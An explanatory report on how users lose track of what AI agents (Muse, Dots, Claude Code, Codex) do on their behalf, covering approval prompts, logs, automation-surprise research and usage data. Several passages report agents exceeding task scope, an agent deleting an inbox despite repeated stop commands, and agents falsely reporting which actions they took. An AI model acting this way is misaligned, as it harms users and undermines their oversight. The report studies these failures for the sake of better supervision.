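# Users losing track of what AI agents have done on their behalf

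## What it means to lose track of an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools or accounts to carry out a task, as well as answer in text. A chatbot asked about removal firms will list some, while an agent with access to the user's email can write to the firms, pick one and pay the deposit. Users lose track of an agent when it acts in their name, from their accounts, and afterwards they do not know what it did, do not see what it commits them to, or find out too late to change it.

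The word "agent" covers a range of systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between person and system broke down. They define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals the user sets, and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Agents vary in how much work they complete between points of human involvement. How a company or user deploys the agent determines that amount, so the same model on the same task can leave one user well informed and another unaware of what the agent did.

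The principal is the person the agent acts for. This is usually whoever typed the request, in which case this report says "user". Scope is the set of actions the user meant to allow, which may be narrower than what the agent's access permits. For example, someone who connects an email account so that an agent can find a booking reference may also have given it the ability to send mail. The software enforces the limits on access, but the limits on scope are mostly known only to the user.

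As Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) explain in *Babysitting AI Agents*, users hand over tasks in short, loosely worded requests that give the agent authority to do the task and a good deal of discretion over how. The agent interprets the request, plans the work, chooses the actions, and then decides how to describe them to the user. Mittal and colleagues call this unavoidable, which seems right, since specifying every step would be most of the work. But it means that the agent whose conduct the user might want to check also writes the account of that conduct.

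### Consumer agents in late 2026

Programmers were the early users of agents. In the autumn of 2026 two very large consumer companies offered them to everyone else.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. According to Meta (2026), Muse sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and shows a "complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". These are the company's own claims about a new product, and users may not read the audit trail even if it is complete.

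OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps and defines what it can do on its own. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts connected. OpenAI at first limited them to more expensive plans, then on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses, including a dot that notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In that example, the user may not know that the task has begun or how it is going.

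Anthropic's Claude apps include Claude Code, for programming, and Claude Cowork. Mittal and colleagues use Cowork as their example of AI moving from answering questions to taking actions.

Adoption figures for Muse vary with what is counted. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, around the start of October, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. Three weeks later, CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said about a quarter of the people who set Muse up use it daily, according to Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news item *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. That would make roughly 2.5 million daily users.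 By late November, Muse had also reached the UK, amid concerns over what user data it may be accessing, as Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* For Claude, Mittal and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic: the share of Claude Code interactions in which users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

### Knowing, understanding and being able to undo

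Suppose a user is moving out of her flat on the 28th and tells her agent to "sort out my move". The agent has access to her email, her calendar and a payment card. It emails three removal firms, accepts a quote from one, cancels her broadband contract and reports "all arranged". These actions go little beyond the emailing, form-filling and buying that Meta and OpenAI advertise.

She may not know what the agent did. "All arranged" does not mention broadband, so she may not learn for some time that her contract is ending. Suppose the broadband company lets customers withdraw a cancellation within two weeks. She could reverse it during that time, but she has no reason to because she doesn't know about it. If she finds out after the two weeks, she can no longer reverse it.

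Suppose she does read in the report that the agent cancelled the broadband from the 21st. She knows what the agent did, but she may miss the consequences, such as another week of living and working in the flat without a connection, or a £120 charge for leaving the contract four months early.

Or suppose she watched the whole thing on screen and understood it all immediately. She still couldn't undo what the agent had done. The removal firm's terms let it keep her deposit if she pulls out, and she can't take back the email that three firms now have, with her address and the date the flat will be empty.

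The separation has limits, because users can't understand the consequences of an action they don't know about. Research on supervising automation uses the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The term doesn't include the ability to intervene.

These distinctions also appear in real incidents. Wang and colleagues coded "limited visibility", where users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do, separately from "insufficient control", where they cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it. They used further categories for errors nobody notices in time, errors people can see but have no chance to stop, and outcomes no one can repair. In one incident, a user could not see which files Claude Cowork was removing from a desktop until about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another,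 an agent kept mass-deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop. Of the 695 incidents, 38 involved limited visibility and 81 involved insufficient control, though an incident could fall into several categories. The counts cover only publicly recorded incidents, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about frequency from them. The visibility count in particular may be too low, because users who never discover what an agent did cannot report it.

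### From the request to the user's understanding

Several steps lie between a user asking an agent to "sort out my move" and her knowing what it has done: the scope, the approval prompt, the action, the activity log, the agent's summary, her reading and her understanding. Information can be lost at any step.

It starts with the scope of the request. "Sort out" arguably included the broadband, but it is less clear whether it included accepting a quote or only collecting some. She may not have decided this herself, but the agent has to. Agents exceeding their scope is a common complaint. Mittal and colleagues extracted 6,623 descriptions of delegation failures from Reddit posts, and 498 of them concerned agents acting outside the intended task.

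An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it runs. It normally comes from the software the agent runs in, and the agent does not decide whether it appears. In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel controls the agent's access to the internet and to connected services. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can suggest an action, which Sentinel then allows, blocks or sends to the user. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. In the house move, a card might show an email to three removal firms without drawing attention to the line about the empty flat, and she might tap "allow" without noticing that line.

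There may also be no prompt, because auto-approve settings let actions run without asking the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options that range from "Always ask", through automatic approval of low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions", which carries a warning and is not in the standard account-wide menu. Some approval cards also offer "Always allow", which approves later requests the user has not yet seen. For files and commands on the user's own computer, OpenAI has a "full access" mode that needs no approval, and an "auto-review" mode in which ChatGPT automatically reviews requests for additional access, but the user learns nothing from the review.

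Much depends on how the software classifies an action. OpenAI's help page lists purchases, messages, deletions and anything difficult to undo as actions that may need additional review. Cancelling a broadband contract through a web form should qualify, provided the software identifies the form as a cancellation.

The action can differ from what she approved. She agreed to a quote of £640, but the terms the agent accepted on the firm's website add £90 for stairs. Or the agent submits the cancellation form and the broadband company never processes it, so she is paying for two connections and believes she is paying for one.

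The activity log records the agent's actions in order. It is useful because the surrounding software writes it as the actions happen, rather than the agent composing it afterwards. But it contains only what passed through the software, in raw form. For the house move, it might have forty lines, one of which records a click on a button marked "Confirm" on the broadband company's site. It would not show the £120 charge or anything the company did next.

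An action receipt is more useful to her at this point. It is a short record of one completed action with outside effects, written for the user to read and check. The surrounding software can produce one, and the outside service often already does. For example, the broadband company's confirmation email gives the end date and the charge, and neither the agent nor its maker wrote it. Unfortunately, the agent also reads the inbox where the email arrives, and may archive or delete it.

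The agent summary is the agent's own account of what it did. "All arranged" is true enough but leaves out nearly everything she would want to know. A summary can also be false. Mittal and colleagues placed 679 of their 6,623 Reddit descriptions, about one in ten, in a category they call execution misrepresentation, in which an agent falsely reports which actions it took. In one, an agent reported that all 15 files in a set were updated when one was not. The posts come from forums where programmers are heavily represented, and people post about what annoys them, so the figure is a share of complaints and not an error rate for summaries.

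| Record | Who writes it | In the house move |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The surrounding software, often around text the agent drafted | A card asking whether to send an email to three firms |
| Activity log | The surrounding software, as each action runs | Forty lines, one of them a click on "Confirm" |
| Action receipt | The surrounding software or the outside service | The broadband company's email with the end date and charge |
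| Agent summary | The agent | "All arranged" |

These records can all be accurate, but they don't help her if she doesn't read them. She sees "all arranged" on her phone at work, is pleased, and never opens the log. Even if she opens every record, she still has to connect the 21st in the broadband email with the 28th in her tenancy, because no single record contains both dates.

### Which facts a user needs

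Not every gap in this chain is a failure, because people delegate so that they don't have to know every step. Mittal and colleagues open their paper with a Reddit user who supervises most of an agent's actions and finds that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. A user who reads each message to each removal firm is in much the same position. According to Wang and colleagues, practitioners often have to choose between an agent that runs the whole task and reports at the end and one that needs approval for every step. They argue that users need controls somewhere in between.

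So the issue is which facts she needs. She can do without the wording of the polite refusals to the two firms she did not hire, but she needs to know that she owes a removal firm £640 or £730, that her broadband ends on the 21st at a cost of £120, that strangers know when the flat will be empty, and how long she has to change any of it. Another user would need different facts. Someone who rarely goes online at home would not care about the week without broadband, and the agent may be unable to tell which sort of user it has.

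The remaining empirical questions are how much users know about what agents have done in their name, and which designs increase that knowledge. Answering the first requires comparing what users believe with what the agent did. Counts of approved prompts or opened logs are only indirect evidence, since people can approve prompts they haven't read and read logs they don't understand. Answering the second requires comparing users who do similar tasks under different designs. Both comparisons should include the time users spend, because if a design interrupted her forty times to keep her fully informed, she would be better off booking the van herself. Whether the law would hold her to the removal contract is a separate question, since she could be bound by terms she knows nothing about.

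## What research on supervising automation predicts

Psychologists were studying how people supervise machines decades before anyone could delegate tasks to AI agents. Most of the people they studied were pilots or industrial plant operators, who had training and instruments and whose job was to pay attention. They still lost track of what the machines were doing, often for reasons that also apply to AI agents.

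### Watching and taking over

When engineers automate an industrial process, they usually keep a human operator to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on earlier studies to argue that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

People struggle to monitor automation because so little happens. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a nearly static display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. A classic way to hold operators' attention was to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts have the same weakness, since users can tap "allow" without reading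 the request.

Taking over from automation fails partly because operators' skills fade without practice and partly because they lack a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in without warning acts on very little information.

Bainbridge also argued that the operator has "an impossible task", however closely he pays attention. The company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks him to check those decisions. He can't do this in real time. At most he can judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and he may not know enough to do that either.

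Later researchers call the operator's current picture "situation awareness". The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into three levels (perception, understanding and projection), each of which depends on the one before it. In the house move, a user who doesn't know the agent cancelled her broadband can't foresee that she will soon be unable to reverse the cancellation.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automating decisions affects situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and then had the system fail. People took longer to decide after the failure, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who work something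 out know it better than people who watch a machine do it. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control the person kept. That suggests a user who picks one of three removal quotes herself will know more about her contract than one who reads that the agent has picked.

Researchers then looked for arrangements between full human control and none. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a fast-changing control task between a person and a computer, on the theory that intermediate levels of automation keep the operator involved.

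Distraction, like boredom, can lead people to do too little checking of automation that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on this complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This looks much more like the situation of someone whose agent asks for permission while she is at work, so an experiment in which people only watch an agent could miss the problem.

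### Automation surprise

Operators can also be wrong about what the machine will do even when they are paying attention. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied this with 20 airline pilots, who each flew a one-hour trip in a Boeing 737 simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours with this kind of automated cockpit, and the other six were finishing their training on it.

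Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine power. Below 64 knots, the pilot has to disconnect it, or it pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it. Only five pilots could predict both key indications the display would show during the takeoff run.

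Later in the flight, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and its indicators disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that the disappearance of an indicator is a poor warning.

Fewer than six of the same pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, while more than 14 struggled with the aborted takeoff and several other unusual problems. A supervisor's understanding can therefore look sound for a long time if only routine work has tested it.

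Many of the failures involved modes, the settings that determine how a system interprets commands and behaves. Someone makes a mode error when they take an action that suits one mode while the system is in another. In one type of cockpit, pilots entered a rate of descent and an angle of descent through the same display, and the numbers looked almost identical. Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list this as a possible cause of the 1992 Airbus crash at Strasbourg, where the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted 3.3 degrees.

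Modern systems can also change mode without a direct command. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which a pilot selected a lower altitude without knowing that doing so at that moment would also put the engines to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

The equivalent for an AI agent would be a user who tapped "Always allow" on a harmless calendar request a month ago. She now gives the agent a loosely worded task, expecting it to ask before doing anything important, but it acts without asking.

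*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) uses the term "automation surprise" for cases where the crew is surprised by what the automation does or fails to do. The risk is greatest when the system acts without having just been instructed to, the user doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from its displays, for example when it flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover.

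### When skipping a prompt is reasonable

This research mostly concerns whether people can keep paying attention. A user also has to decide whether attention is worth its cost. Reading an approval prompt pays only if:

(chance the action is harmful) × (chance that reading catches it) × (loss) > cost of reading

In an example with invented figures, an agent produces 100 prompts a day, and each takes 10 seconds to read. One in 5,000 would allow something harmful, and a user who reads it catches the problem half the time. On average, she has to read 10,000 prompts to catch one problem, which takes about 28 hours spread over 100 days. If she values her time at £20 an hour, those hours are worth about £560. Reading every prompt is worthwhile only if the average harmful action would do more damage than that, as losing 15 years of family photographs would but a badly chosen restaurant would not.

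Assuming she catches half is optimistic, given what Bainbridge wrote about vigilance. If she catches one in ten, the time spent per catch rises to about 139 hours.

The user also doesn't know how often prompts involve harmful actions, and experience is a poor guide. After ten days and 1,000 prompts, about 82% of users in this example would have encountered no harmful action. If the true rate were ten times lower, the figure would be 98%. Most users would have the same experience at either rate, and would reasonably conclude that reading the prompts is a waste of time.

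Skipping prompts can be reasonable for each person and still cause a lot of harm in total. If a million people skip their prompts at the hypothetical rate, their agents take 20,000 harmful actions a day. Some of the losses fall on others, such as people who receive a mistaken email, so a user who considers only her own losses will read too little.

The calculation also leaves out what the user learns from reading a prompt, because it counts only the chance to stop something. If she skips the prompt for a sensible booking, she saves 10 seconds but may never find out that the booking exists. Skipping can therefore be a good way to manage risk and still leave her unaware of what the agent did on her behalf.

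The value of reading a prompt also varies a great deal. Suppose one payment request in 100 contains a mistake and the typical mistake costs £90. If she again has an even chance of catching it, reading the request saves 45p on average and costs less than 6p of her time. So she should read payment requests carefully and approve most others unread, which works as long as she can tell the two apart without reading them. Whether she can depends partly on when the software asks and how it labels the request.

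### How far the cockpit resembles a consumer agent

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley judged that the warnings in Bainbridge's paper still applied forty years later. She added new ones, including that people have difficulty understanding AI and seeing its limitations. But consumer agents differ from cockpits in several ways, so some predictions apply to them better than others.

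Users' mental models of their agents will probably have larger gaps than the pilots' models of their automation. The pilots had trained on one system with a fixed set of functions, and most still misjudged it in unusual conditions. Users of consumer agents typically have no training and set open-ended tasks, and the agent may handle the same request differently next week. Woods and Sarter credit crews' expertise with keeping most surprises from becoming accidents, but few users have comparable expertise with agents.

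Users of agents will probably also get weaker feedback than pilots, who can check the autopilot against the altimeter. Often a user has only the agent's own account. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Agents often compensate for problems. If the cheapest removal firm's website crashes, an agent might book a more expensive firm and report "all arranged". The user would have to notice that something is missing from the report, and the pilots were slow to notice when their indicators vanished.

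Users of AI agents are also likely to discover surprises later than pilots do. A pilot can see within seconds that an aircraft has failed to level off, but a user may see no effect from a cancelled broadband contract until the connection stops working.

The predictions about emergency takeover are less relevant. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, finish instantly, so the user's task is to find out in time to reverse them. An agent that is steadily deleting an inbox is an exception. Fading skill also matters less for everyday errands, since people are unlikely to forget how to email a removal firm, but it is a more serious concern for programmers who have to judge an agent's code. The half-hour limit on vigilance hardly applies to a user who closed the app after typing her request.

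Bainbridge's "impossible task" is easier in one respect for someone using an AI agent. Bainbridge's operator had to check decisions that the computer made better than he could, but the user knows best what she wanted. If something shows her that her broadband will end on the 21st, she can see immediately that she didn't want that. She can also often check later, without time pressure, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers under those conditions. A clear record in the evening might therefore help a user more than forty prompts during the day, though this extrapolates from control rooms and assumes that she opens the record.

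The theory has a mixed record even in control rooms. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning look back on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance. The older research is more useful for identifying what might go wrong with AI agents than for estimating how often it will.

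### Whether agents push people out of the loop

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that supervising agents leaves people progressively less able to supervise them. Oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. They argue that extended use of AI weakens all three, and that current agents do little to support them.

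Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence about attention than about ability. On attention, they can draw on the automation research and on programmers' accounts of how dull it is to approve an agent's work all day. On ability, they cite research on deskilling and weaker critical thinking, much of it from other kinds of AI use. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from supervising an agent's purchases. They also cite a study in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts are risky, but people take shortcuts for many reasons, so the study doesn't show that the developers had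 become less capable of checking.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users accept their work. A tired user approves quickly, especially if the explanation is easy to read. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. In the house move, the user would probably approve a card reading "Confirm removal, £640" faster than one that also mentions £90 for stairs. The mechanism is plausible, since it requires only that users sometimes approve work without checking it carefully. But Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and don't show it happening in a deployed agent.

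People may adapt to supervising agents, as they did to using search engines. One argument against this is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as a plan unfolds, which is much harder to keep up with. Another is that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good arguments that close supervision will stay difficult, but they are less persuasive about users who adapt by supervising less and choosing more carefully what to supervise.

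*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or the system had a good record. Several had deliberately decided that low-priority work didn't deserve the effort. On this view, selective checking is efficient delegation, and a user who reads everything wastes effort.

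But some participants in the same interviews stopped checking carefully without meaning to. One participant said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another started checking properly again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. In a follow-up experiment with 36 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily caught visible failures but often missed silent ones while feeling confident.

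Users can delegate efficiently only if they can tell which actions deserve a closer look. If the agent's mistakes are visible, or the software reliably marks risky requests, a user can ignore the rest with little risk. But if one harmful request in 5,000 looks like all the others, she has no basis for choosing which to check, and is as likely to miss it as a user who isn't paying attention. A high approval rate is consistent with both efficient delegation and inattention, because nearly all the requests are harmless. To tell them apart, researchers need to know whether users slow down or refuse more often when a request is harmful.

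## Usage records on approving, skipping approval and interrupting

Companies that run agents can count how often users approve an agent's requests, turn those requests off or interrupt the agent. These records cover hundreds of thousands of people doing their own work, which no experiment can match. But nearly all the published figures are about programming, and most come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, for a long time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file.

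### How often users approve

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Both figures are shares of prompts, so users who answer more prompts count for more. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts or users behind either figure, or the period it counted.

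If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3% in five months. That is a little surprising, because many users were switching off prompts for routine commands, so the remaining prompts should have been for more doubtful ones. Users may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or Anthropic may have counted refusals differently.

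Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Anthropic takes the gap between plans and commands as a sign that people scrutinize plans and click through commands. This is plausible, since a plan is in ordinary language and the user knows what she wanted, while commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found 31 cases in which the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. One such command looks like a routine software installation but runs whatever code is in the installation script. Still, users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a command that lists files.

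A 97% approval rate could also come from careful reading. At the earlier example's rate of one harmful prompt in 5,000, a user who refused only the harmful requests would approve 99.98% of prompts, and a user who never read any would approve 100%. Rounded to the nearest percent, both rates are 100%. The 3% of refusals suggest that people read at least some prompts, but those people could be refusing clumsy commands and approving dangerous ones.

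The average could also hide large differences between users. It would be the same if everyone refused 3% of prompts, or if 90% of prompts went to people who approve everything and 10% to people who refuse 30% of theirs. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that habits vary. Some participants pay attention to each request, one clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes goes straight to bypassing them.

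### How users remove the prompts

Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, which lets a certain kind of command run without approval. They can also click "don't ask again" on a prompt, or start a session in a mode that bypasses all prompts. Anthropic published figures for all three in August 2026.

| What users did | Share | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, as of June 2026 |
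| Used bypass mode, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command | 62% | Users, period not stated |
| Started with prompts bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions, period not stated |

Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter, a program such as Python that executes whatever code it receives. Anthropic calls the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether the percentages are of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically anything, or only of those who wrote a rule, which would mean that about half did. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

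These rules can give an agent more access than the user had in mind. Anthropic noted in March that many users write blanket rules for convenience. Someone tired of approving the same harmless Python script might allow all Python commands, thinking of the rule as permission to run that script. The agent can then also use Python to delete a folder without an approval prompt appearing.

The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it counts both users who bypass every prompt every day and users who once clicked "don't ask again" on a command that lists files. The 25% figure better indicates how much work runs without prompts, though it gives more weight to people who start many sessions.

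A recorded setting also doesn't always reflect a deliberate choice. In July 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained on its forum, in a thread called *Run mode not respected*, about a pre-ticked box on an approval prompt. Clicking "Run" for one command with the box ticked switched the user's general setting to automatic review. Cursor confirmed this behaviour in its reply and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent. In a usage log, that user would look like someone who had chosen fewer prompts.

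OpenAI has seen similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users of the company's coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python", but gives no percentage. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another run of Codex with approvals turned off.

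Outsiders can't easily check such figures. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), saved approvals sit in a personal settings file that users don't upload with the rest of a project, so researchers can't count them from public code.

### Whether experienced users watch more or see less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes as people gain experience. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their interactive Claude Code sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

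More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to stop the agent. Experienced users let it work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as evidence of "some form of active monitoring", and argues that users don't need to approve every action if they can intervene when it matters.

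But the same figures would appear if experienced users were seeing less of what the agent did and stopping it only when a problem was obvious. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but under auto-approve she has to interrupt it, so part of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals. The two trends are also separate averages, so the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. Even among users who had reached 750 sessions, most sessions weren't on full auto-approve, and many of the interruptions could have come from those sessions.

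The experienced users are also unusual, because reaching 750 sessions between late September and mid-February required about five a day on average. People who use Claude Code that heavily may have supervised it differently from the start, so the trend may partly reflect who kept using it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step.

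The reasons for interrupting partly support both readings. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. This could be enough if the agent rarely goes wrong, but the logs don't include the mistakes nobody noticed.

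Users also have many actions to follow. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each instruction set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. People made only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Instructions from users who appeared to be experts at the task set off 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read ten actions.

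Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged group of users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. People who run agents in parallel may still check on each one, but they can't watch two closely at the same time.

The best independent evidence is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of instructions, they waited until the agent had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. So these users did actively check the agent's work, but mostly after it had acted.

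Baumann and colleagues also found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In Anthropic's data, Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted. The difference might come from the users or the counting method, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will ask whenever the user should know something.

Security flaws offer a rough test of whether users catch problems they can't readily see. In 41% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new potential flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where the human wrote all the code and 0.15 where the human and agent shared the work. Differences in users and projects may explain some of this gap, but the results still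 suggest that users can object to an agent's work at a normal rate while missing problems that don't show up on screen.

Anthropic is probably right that many experienced users are still paying attention, but its figures are much weaker evidence that those users know what the agent has done.

### What other companies have published

No other company appears to have published an approval rate for human users that can be compared with Anthropic's. The closest figures come from Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, but an automated reviewer handled them instead and approved 713 (99%). That rate doesn't measure how OpenAI's staff respond to permission prompts.

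OpenAI's larger study of Codex, with researchers from three universities, measures how much people use it. Among active users at outside organizations, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17%, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The Next Web reported that requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, and noted that every statistic came from OpenAI. These figures don't show whether people supervised Codex more closely as they handed over more work.

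Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that a figure from Cursor jumped from 10% to around 40% within a month, but the heading and text define the figure differently. The heading describes the share of AI changes that developers accept without manual review, while the text describes the share of developers who no longer check the code personally. These shares can differ because a small number of very heavy users could account for 40% of changes. A developer can also let an agent save its changes without a manual step and read them later.

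Public code offers a record that doesn't depend on the companies. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, found in autumn 2026 that only 3.5% of the accepted change proposals it attributed to Codex had any recorded GitHub review beforehand. That share is low, but developers working alone often accept their own changes and may have read the code elsewhere. The data cover only public projects, and Amplifying's *Coding Agents* warns readers to treat the counts as minimums.

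Even less usage data is public for consumer agents. No approval, bypass or interruption rates appear to be public for Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots. Anthropic analysed 1.2 million sessions of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, from May 2026, but The Decoder's account describes a breakdown by type of work rather than by how users supervised the agent. No company appears to have published how often users open an agent's activity log, including Meta, which promises a complete audit trail.

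### How far the records can be trusted and applied

Coding is a poor guide to how people supervise agents that handle email or shopping, because developers can run tests, compare versions and often restore an earlier one. In the February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models as irreversible, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer, which is routine work for a consumer agent. Users may supervise more carefully when mistakes are permanent, but they also have fewer chances to correct the ones they miss.

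*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that users of two of the five browser agents it examined couldn't easily intervene once they had sent a request. A low interruption rate in such a product would mostly reflect its design.

Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring. Both approval rates appeared in articles promoting auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, and a high approval rate helps the case for it. In February Anthropic presented auto-approve as compatible with active oversight, and in August it presented manual approval as largely reflexive. These positions are consistent, and both favour fewer prompts. Anthropic chose which figures to release, though its commercial interest is no reason to think they are false. The figures are also becoming dated, because auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans on 14 August.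 Approval rates from before then describe users who saw prompts far more often.

Companies could collect more informative records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice deliberately incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they take effect. Approving a long command in half a second shows that the user didn't read it, but a slow approval is ambiguous because the user may have been doing something else. Planted errors are a better test. Anthropic used one in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, but no company appears to have published results from users doing their own work.

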